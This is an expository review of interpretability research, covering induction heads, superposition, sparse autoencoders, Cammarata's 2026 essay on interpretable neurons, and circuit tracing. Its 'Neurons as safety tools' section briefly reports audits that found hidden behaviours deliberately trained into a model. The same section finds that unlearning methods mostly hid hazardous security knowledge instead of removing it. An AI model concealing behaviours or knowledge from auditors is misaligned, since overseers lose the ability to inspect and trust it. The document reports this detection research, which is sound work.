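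One of their diagrams was wrong because a bug in their software had hidden some of the connections between heads. Olah later published a corrected version. The main connection was still there, but two of the induction heads also used a first-layer head that attended to the last several tokens, so the circuit was somewhat less simple than they had first thought.

An outside test supported the basic explanation but showed that it was incomplete. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) included a comment by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had found the same heads in its own two-layer models. His group replaced the previous-token head's attention with an exact rule, "always attend to the previous token", which recovered 99% of the performance lost when they removed the head. A rule that limited the induction head's attention to exact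 matches and the first token recovered about 65%, and adding a rule for two-token matches recovered another 10 points, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

### A sudden change early in training

Both papers also covered in-context learning, a language model's ability to use what it has read in a prompt to make better predictions later in it. This ability matters for safety because a model's behaviour can change with the prompt long after training, which makes it harder to anticipate. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, even in large models.

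Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, saving copies of each during a single training run. Some were small models with one to six layers, either attention-only or with MLP layers. Others were ordinary language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and the rest had an altered design. Analysing the weights of large models was impractical, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head had to attend to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, and make the model more likely to predict that token.

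They measured in-context learning with the model's loss, which is −log p when the model gives probability p to the correct next token. Their score is the difference between the average loss at the 50th token and at the 500th. In the ordinary language models, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token's probability, as a geometric average, is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

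Induction heads formed in the same period. The training curve also had a visible bump, which is unusual because most new abilities affect too few tokens to show up in the average. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. When tested on the opening of *Harry Potter* after this period, the model was much better at completing "The Dursleys", which had occurred before. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

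Two things that appear together may still have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested one themselves: perhaps this is when a model learns to combine its layers at all, which would allow induction heads and several other mechanisms to form at once. To get better evidence, they changed the design so that a single layer could match on the previous token. Each head could mix a token's key with the key before it:

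kⱼ ← s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

where training sets s between 0 and 1. With s near 0, the key at "river" is the key for "lamp", and the head doesn't need help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did go through the jump, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. Matching on the previous token is therefore enough to produce the jump in small models, though large models might still use additional mechanisms.

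### Causal for small models, correlational for large ones

The most direct test is ablation, removing a head and measuring how the model's performance changes. In small attention-only models, nearly all of the in-context learning score depended on induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the score, apparently because the model became worse at ordinary predictions, so the context could help more.

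Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers. Removing a head may simply disrupt neurons that rely on a certain level of input, or two heads may do the same job so that removing either one has little effect. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their full-size models because doing so would have taken too much compute. Larger models have more heads to remove, and each test takes longer, so the total compute grows roughly as N^1.33 for N parameters. Testing the 13-billion-parameter model would therefore have taken about 10,000 times as much compute as testing the 13-million-parameter one.

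For large models, the researchers had to rely on other evidence. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that met the strict definition on random tokens but also did more sophisticated things. One attended to the corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on the categories of the two words, and gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. These heads seemed to match similar things instead of identical ones. They make it plausible that such heads account for most in-context learning in large models, but a few chosen examples can't prove it.

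Olsson and colleagues rated each kind of evidence for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the design shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing induction heads lowers the score | Strong | Medium | Not tested |
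| Some induction heads also handle abstract patterns | – | – | Plausibility only |
| The known mechanism explains the ability | Weak | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones in these measurements | – | – | Analogy only |

The ratings were fair, but the score had a limitation that affected every row. After the jump, it stayed near 0.4 for all models with more than one layer, whatever their size. Large models were better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score misses because it compares the 50th and 500th tokens. A two-layer model scores as well as one with 13 billion parameters, which is odd if in-context learning means picking up a new task from a few examples, as GPT-3 was famous for doing. Olsson and colleagues knew of this narrower meaning and deliberately chose the broader one.

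### Do induction heads explain learning from examples?

Later researchers removed induction heads from larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on repeated artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good causal evidence that the models relied on induction heads for this task, though it is the kind of task on which those heads should matter most.

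*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found more mixed results in small public models. Removing the single strongest induction head clearly reduced in-context copying in three models but had a weak or uncertain effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth reduced copying about as much or more, so induction heads aren't the whole mechanism even for copying.

The most important challenge concerned learning from examples, usually called few-shot learning. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports removing 1% and 3% of heads in two models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Earlier ablation studies had found that few-shot accuracy fell significantly without induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, first found the same, then showed that a different kind of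 head was probably responsible.

They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming a country's capital. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the averaged output. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

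In seven of the 12 models Yin and Steinhardt studied, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, so removing induction heads could also remove some of the ability to represent tasks. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell about as little as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

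They also repeated the measurement from 2022. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the difference between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did. The two groups measured different abilities, so both findings can be correct. But the results count against the broader reading of the 2022 hypothesis, that induction heads are also the main mechanism of few-shot learning. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head were about equally important for few-shot learning, so extrapolating from small models would have given the wrong answer.

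Induction heads might still be a necessary step in training. Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and never saw the reverse. They speculated that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a closely related idea by ignoring, during training, the model's errors on any token it could have predicted by copying. In the lamp sequence, they would ignore errors on the second "river", because "lamp river" has already occurred, but not on the second "lamp", because "seven lamp" has not.

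This removed 31.7% of the training signal, which helps explain why the arrival of induction heads is visible in the overall training curve. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model had fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random tokens ended 66% below an ordinary model's. The lost training signal didn't cause this drop. After 5,000 steps, a model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens during training could repeat sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the model trained without copying.

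Şahin and colleagues then gave both main models 34 few-shot tasks that usually require an answer not found in the prompt. The ordinary model averaged 20.6%, and the model trained without copying averaged 19.5%. When they also made sure that no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the other rose to 22.1%, so part of the ordinary model's success had come from copying answers. The model trained without copying also developed function-vector heads, and it never went through the sudden jump.

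The scores are low, and the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind, though a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. The altered training weakened induction heads without eliminating them, so the experiment didn't test whether a model could do without them. The results still show that few-shot learning doesn't need the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues had seen in every model with more than one layer.

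Two papers from October 2026 support this narrower view of what induction heads do. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* confirms Yin and Steinhardt's finding in three more models. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks, and induction heads mattered more for the difference in loss. Still, in the two models with unusual designs, few-shot performance depended on induction heads more than it did in the standard one. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, researchers gave 1.7-billion-parameter models a built-in component for copying earlier text, which left them with much less need to learn induction heads. On one test, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied random sequences better.

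## Do networks mix unrelated concepts in one neuron?

The circuits approach depends on knowing what the neurons at each end of a weight respond to. The Clarity team knew from the start that some neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. For about six years, most of the field took this as a sign that networks store more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons, and researchers built new tools to separate the concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his former colleagues had misread their best evidence.

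### The cat-and-car neuron

The standard example is 4e:55, a neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rejected the idea that it detects something these have in common, because feature visualization produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They called such neurons polysemantic.

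A few polysemantic neurons would be a nuisance, but many would undermine the method, because the group read circuits one weight at a time. Suppose one neuron responds to cats and cars, a later neuron responds to kittens and trucks, and the weight between them is +2. The weight may be positive because cars are evidence for trucks, because cats are evidence for kittens, or both, and we can't tell which from the weight alone. If each neuron has five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and a chain of three neurons has 125 combinations of meanings. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a network into one with pure neurons or to train networks without any polysemantic neurons.

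Olah and colleagues also found a circuit that seemed to explain why some neurons respond to unrelated concepts. A neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer seemed to have no pure car detector, and the network spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly seemed to detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from everything else, so the mixing didn't look like a failure to tell cars and dogs apart. The researchers called this superposition. They thought it saved neurons and did little harm because cars and dogs rarely appear together.

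An invented example with four neurons shows how a later layer could recover the car. Long-haired dogs activate neurons 1 and 2, short-haired dogs activate neurons 3 and 4, and cars activate neurons 1 and 3. A later neuron with the weights +1, −1, +1 and −1 gets a total of 2 for a car and 0 for either kind of dog. The four neurons together indicate a car, though none of them responds only to cars. This only works if some later neuron combines them this way. Olah and colleagues said that later layers could separate the two features, but they didn't trace the neurons that did so.

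### Five features in two dimensions

In 2022 Anthropic researchers, Olah among them, built networks small enough to show when superposition is worthwhile. The input to each network is a list x of n features. A feature is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild the list:

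h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Training minimizes the average over many inputs of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Column i of W is the direction in which the network stores feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network can at best keep the m most important features and drop the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. The researchers gave one network five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always present (S = 0), it stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the others. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a regular pentagon.

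Each arrow in the pentagon is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. If the five arrows share a suitable length, the dot product of each arrow with itself is 1.45, with a neighbour 0.45, and with either of the others −1.17. We set every bias to −0.45.

If only feature 1 is present, with the value 1, the five totals are 1.45, 0.45, −1.17, −1.17 and 0.45. Adding the bias and applying ReLU gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, which matches the input exactly. If features 1 and 3 are both present, their arrows partly cancel, leaving a sum that points towards feature 2. The output is then 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0, which is zero for both features that are present and positive for feature 2, which is absent.

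Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose all five are equally important and always either 0 or 1. With one feature present, the pentagon makes no error, while a network that stores only two features misses it three times out of five, for an average error of 0.6. With two features present, the pentagon's average error is 1.3 and the other network's is 1.2. At 90% sparsity, exactly one feature is present in 33% of inputs and two or more in only 8%, so the pentagon's average error is much lower overall.

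This established that a trained network can use superposition and gain from it. It left open whether the features in real networks are sparse and independent enough for superposition. The researchers also found that when space was short, the network could instead merge features that tend to occur together, keeping only what they had in common. This result matters for one of Cammarata's experiments.

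A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, though many people came to treat any such neuron as evidence of it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other explanations. The simplest is that features may lie at right angles without lining up with the neurons. If cats give two neurons the values (1, 1) and cars give them (1, −1), the first neuron responds to cats and cars, but there are only two features for two neurons, and they don't interfere. Features may also take a form that isn't a direction, or the network may represent combinations of properties without having a separate feature for each.

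Some direct evidence came from language models. In 2023, researchers trained simple classifiers on small sets of neurons to find which ones carried a given feature. They found clear examples of neurons dedicated to one feature, and of features spread over several neurons that each responded to many other things.

### Cleaner neurons, or a second network

Anthropic first tried to train models whose neurons mixed fewer concepts. In 2022 it replaced the usual activation function with SoLU (softmax linear unit), which multiplies each neuron's total by its softmax share of the layer. If four neurons have totals of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the first gets a share of 87% and the others get 4.3% each, so the outputs are about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If all four totals are 1, each output is 0.25. A single strong neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a signal spread over many neurons shrinks,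 which discourages superposition.

In a blind comparison, SoLU raised the share of neurons that researchers could readily interpret from about 35% to about 60%. But the models with SoLU performed worse until the researchers added a step that rescales the outputs. They suspected that this step let the network use small activations again, which would mean that SoLU had made some features clearer while hiding others more deeply.

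The approach that took over was to leave the model as it was and train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, on its activations. For a layer's activations x, it computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ x + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

and training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The list f is usually much longer than x, and each column of W_d is the direction of one learned feature. The first term rewards an accurate copy of the activations, and the second rewards using few features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. For the pentagon, a perfect sparse autoencoder would take the two compressed numbers and return five, usually with no more than one above zero.

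In 2023 Anthropic used this method on a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained lists of between 512 and about 131,000 features, and studied one list of 4,096 in detail. Some features responded to Arabic script, others to DNA sequences or base64 text. A rater scored features and neurons without knowing which was which, and the features scored far higher. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The researchers also found that a feature in a short list often split into several finer ones in a longer list. This splitting had no obvious stopping point, so they couldn't use the method to determine how many features the model had.

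The following year they applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to insecure code, deception and flattery, which made the results seem directly useful for safety.

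### What the autoencoders left out

Anthropic's three autoencoders reproduced Claude 3 Sonnet's activations only roughly, leaving up to 35% of the variation unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the 34 million features never became active in a large sample of text.

Replacing a layer's activations with an autoencoder's copy of them makes the model's predictions worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed a stricter measure of this damage, based on the computing power needed to train an equally bad model. He estimated that this was usually less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the amount used to train the original. Researchers usually reported the damage as a small rise in loss, but each further reduction in loss takes more computing power than the last, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. His estimate was for one autoencoder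 in one layer, and anyone studying a circuit would need several.

In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoders could be useful even though they copy a model's activations poorly. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the training data had not covered. Simple classifiers trained on the original activations did better than those trained on autoencoder features, and the team decided to put less work into autoencoders.

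Also in 2025, researchers at the University of Bristol ran a version of the randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. An AI system then wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers checked how well the description predicted the feature's activations. The scores were similar for random and trained models. Even in a random network, the activations carry information about the current token, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is something the model learned, though the result doesn't mean that features from trained models are worthless.

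These problems made returning to neurons more attractive. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons were as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features, even though one of the main arguments for autoencoders had been that neurons would make circuits hopelessly large. They also built a complete method for tracing circuits through neurons.

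### Cammarata re-examines the evidence

Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, had been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, and his essay is about evidence he had helped collect. He and Olah found the car circuit in 2019. It was the only example of its kind they published, and he says it was the only one he ever saw.

Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that was thought to store the car. In the four-neuron example, the neuron with weights +1, −1, +1 and −1 would not exist. Without it, there is no reason to think the network stores a car in the dog neurons. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit in which a pure feature spreads over unrelated neurons and a later layer recovers it.

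高 (2026), a Chinese trade journalist, reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata's team cut connections, traced signals through the circuit, and concluded that the "dog" neurons respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, such as a car seen from the front. Later layers then use this information for both cars and dogs. On this reading, feature visualization had produced images of dogs because the training photographs contain so many of them.

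Cammarata similarly thinks 4e:55 responds to V shapes, such as a fox's pointed face, a flame, the front of some cars and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round things, including balls, wheels and round faces, push its total furthest below zero. The team reached this explanation by looking at both extremes of the total and using a newer kind of feature visualization, which keeps the synthetic image's activations close to those that photographs produce.

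This directly contradicts Olah and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that the neuron was not responding to anything cats and cars share. They relied on feature visualization, which later studies have given good reasons to trust less. Still, the new reading also has to explain the furry legs, which don't appear among 高's examples. The curve detectors suggest a good test. If the neuron detects V shapes, plain drawings of a V should activate it strongly, and the response should fade as the angle opens.

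### A cleaner InceptionV1

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly understandable. The smaller versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds.

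This is good evidence that a network can classify photographs well without being tangled. It is weaker evidence about the original network, whose design still produces messy late layers when Cammarata retrains it. He followed the least clear neurons he could find in those layers and concluded that they had grown into neighbouring concepts, but he was judging selected cases. The result also conflicts with experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people found newer image networks no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Those experiments covered neurons throughout the networks and used older visualizations, which may explain some of the difference. They would be worth repeating on Cammarata's network.

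高's most direct test of superposition was to shrink an early layer of InceptionV1. He reports that he cut the layer, 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons was understandable, but broader than the original ones. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced the ten separate curve detectors. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by mixing unrelated features, these ten should have been hard to interpret.

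That striking result doesn't quite refute the theory, because curves in different orientations often occur in the same photograph, and Anthropic's toy networks had also merged features that tend to occur together. The theory predicts superposition mainly for features that rarely occur together, such as the names of two obscure towns. A better test would use a layer with many rare, unrelated features, and language models probably have many more such features than the early layers of vision models do.

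高 also reports that the sparse autoencoders' features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, which suggests that the autoencoders created some of the mixing they were meant to remove. This is hard to reconcile with Gorton's experiments on the same network, where an autoencoder split a neuron that responded to two kinds of curve into separate features for each kind. Both results could be right for different neurons, but testing that would require comparing the methods on the same neurons.

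### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition for explaining why neurons respond to such varied things. In his account, a neuron learns to respond to one case, then to a related one, and then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The last step looks arbitrary to someone who hasn't seen the one before it. He and his colleagues had briefly described the idea in their 2021 article on multimodal neurons.

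A patient person can connect almost anything in three or four steps. 高 illustrates this with a neuron whose associations run from yellow rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. If that counts as coherent, almost any mixture would.

But the two explanations imply different things about training. If neurons grow by offshoots, each new response should be closely related to an existing one. If the network packs features wherever they interfere least, new responses should often be unrelated to the old ones. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow during training, and the offshoot explanation has held in every case he has checked. The strongest version of this test would be to predict the next offshoot before it appears.

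### What does "one main job" mean?

The claim that attracted the most attention concerns Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. In Qwen and Llama models, an MLP neuron multiplies two totals, each of which it computes from the residual stream x with its own weights:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The first factor is called the gate. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns very negative ones into nearly zero. If the gate's total is 3 and the other total is 2, the activation is about 2.86 × 2 = 5.7. If the other total is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7. When the gate's total is very negative, the activation is close to zero either way. A neuron can therefore respond strongly in two directions, positive and negative, which Cammarata calls its poles.

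From preliminary checks, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He found similar results in models with trillions of parameters. By contrast, in 2023 OpenAI's automated project, which he started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

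Some of that change comes from better tools and different models, and some from what Cammarata counts. Treating the poles separately makes each unit simpler, so a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two successes. The number also depends on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is still one job is a matter of taste. Cammarata says all this himself, warns against taking the number too precisely, and says he restored it only because early readers felt lost without one.

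One of his examples shows a more basic problem. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations seemed to have nothing to do with the ship. Closer inspection showed that the neuron was often active because "boat" was about to come next. The software had missed this because it only looked at the preceding text, not at what the neuron was helping the model to predict.

### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

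When a neuron fires and what it adds to the residual stream are separate questions because different weights determine each. The weights g and u determine when the neuron fires. It then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is another fixed list of weights. A neuron can fire in many unrelated situations, but w is the same in all of them, so only the size and sign of its contribution change.

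*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires in a passage about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. If we look only at the inputs, the neuron seems as polysemantic as one that responds to both cats and cars. But in both passages it contributes the name "John". An automated description based on what made the neuron fire didn't mention the name.

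Jasmine Shone did this work as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, with Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic. To read what a neuron adds, they used the J-lens, a tool that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

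They found that facts are spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had thought. They usually had to change a lot of neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled the fact.

The 1% figure covers only what a neuron adds at one moment. It doesn't rule out a neuron that fires for unrelated reasons, which is what people asked about 4e:55. The J-lens may also miss part of what a neuron adds, because Gurnee and colleagues describe the concepts a model can put into words as a small part of what it processes. A neuron might add "John" and also something unnamed that later layers use, and the J-lens would probably miss the unnamed part.

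In Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later ones used its output, and sorted these patterns into groups they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but the researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

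| Study | What makes a neuron fire | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | The main measure: whether the strong activations at each pole belong together | Considered in some examples |
| Shone and Dunlap | Used for comparison | The main measure: which concepts a neuron adds |
| Tigges and colleagues | Earlier neurons that drive it, and predictions from a written description | Later neurons that use it, and the damage from removing it |

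Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is easy because almost any passage about Colorado, for example, looks different from random text. The Tübingen experiments were similarly easy when they used photographs from opposite extremes.

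Two other tests were harder, and a vague story about offshoots wouldn't be enough to do well on either. In one, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replaced the real activations with these estimates. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. In the other, agents used descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

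### Neurons as safety tools

Shone and Dunlap then tested whether neurons were useful in practice, since Google DeepMind had found sparse autoencoders disappointing in that respect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they chose neurons for tasks such as detecting harmful text, without any extra training. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but like the autoencoders, they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour.

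Comparing each neuron in a model with its counterpart in the original version also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into the model. This is similar to the Clarity team's auditing game. The researchers also examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about computer security. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

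### How many neurons does one token need?

Knowing what each neuron does would be of limited help if a model used most of its neurons on every token. To test whether a model does this, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They concluded that neurons have most of their influence when they fire strongly, which is also when the descriptions work best.

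inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how general this is. The pseudonymous group measured 23 open models and asked how many neurons each one had to keep on every token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In all four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

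The group also found that Goodfire's figure made the result look somewhat better than it was. Goodfire had left untouched an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into similar groups. The group hasn't yet checked whether this is true of the model Goodfire used.

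Bushnaq's argument about sparse autoencoders also applies here. In a strong model, even a 2.9% rise in loss could be equivalent to losing a good deal of training. Some of the model's abilities may depend on the weak activations that were removed, which Goodfire's descriptions explain least.

These numbers are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job. But even if every neuron had a perfect label, fully explaining one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model would still require working out how roughly 286,000 neurons combine.

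### The sceptics

The essay spread well beyond the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire. Other researchers were less impressed, and Newsroom America (2026) summarizes several replies that MIT Technology Review collected.

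Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. That was a reasonable view of an essay that calls itself a working hypothesis, but the November papers have added measurements. Neel Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. His number and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function a person can name, while Hilton is talking about the whole computation, including how neurons work together. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much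 combinations of neurons matter.

Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), concerned the text on which researchers test their explanations. It praised Goodfire's work but pointed out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished designs. It also returned to the original purpose of this research, which was to predict what a model will do in untested situations. An explanation can fit a neuron's behaviour in ordinary text and still omit a rare second role. For example, a neuron for Colorado in Goodfire's paper occasionally responds to tornadoes. That second role is harmless, but an auditor looking for hidden behaviour most needs to know about the rare cases.

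## Is complete reverse engineering still the goal?

Olah once imagined turning an entire network into readable code. By December 2026, the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal and were working mostly on safety problems in current models. Some researchers elsewhere, including Leo Gao at OpenAI and Cammarata at Goodfire, were still hopeful about full understanding. Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025, was the fullest attempt to explain a commercial model.

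### A readable substitute

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a language model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that people could read more easily. The transcoder learns to approximate the MLP layers' outputs from their inputs, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from those same activations. It uses many features, which are mostly inactive. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one.

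Let x(l) be the residual stream at layer l, and y(l) the output of the original MLP layer. The features' activations a(l) and the imitation ŷ(l) are

a(l) = JumpReLU(W(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σₖ D(k, l) a(k), for all layers k up to l

JumpReLU leaves a total unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. W holds the weights features use to read from the stream, and D holds the weights they use to write. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ and y, summed over the layers, plus a penalty for using many features at once.

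The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They then replaced all of the 18-layer model's MLP layers with its largest transcoder, and the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To avoid inflating the score with easy cases, they left out prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident. The result is impressive, but an explanation that fails on half the prompts can't substitute for the model.

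They therefore corrected the substitute for each prompt they studied. At each layer and token, they measured the difference between its output and the original's and added it back as an "error node". They also copied the attention shares from the original model and held them fixed, as Elhage and colleagues had done in 2021. These corrections guarantee that the substitute produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

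### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether it had first identified the state as Texas or had memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what on this one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The connection from one feature to another has a strength equal to the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. With the attention shares fixed, these contributions add up to the second feature's total input.

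Here is an invented example for a feature that makes the model say "Austin".

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 2 | 1 | 2 |
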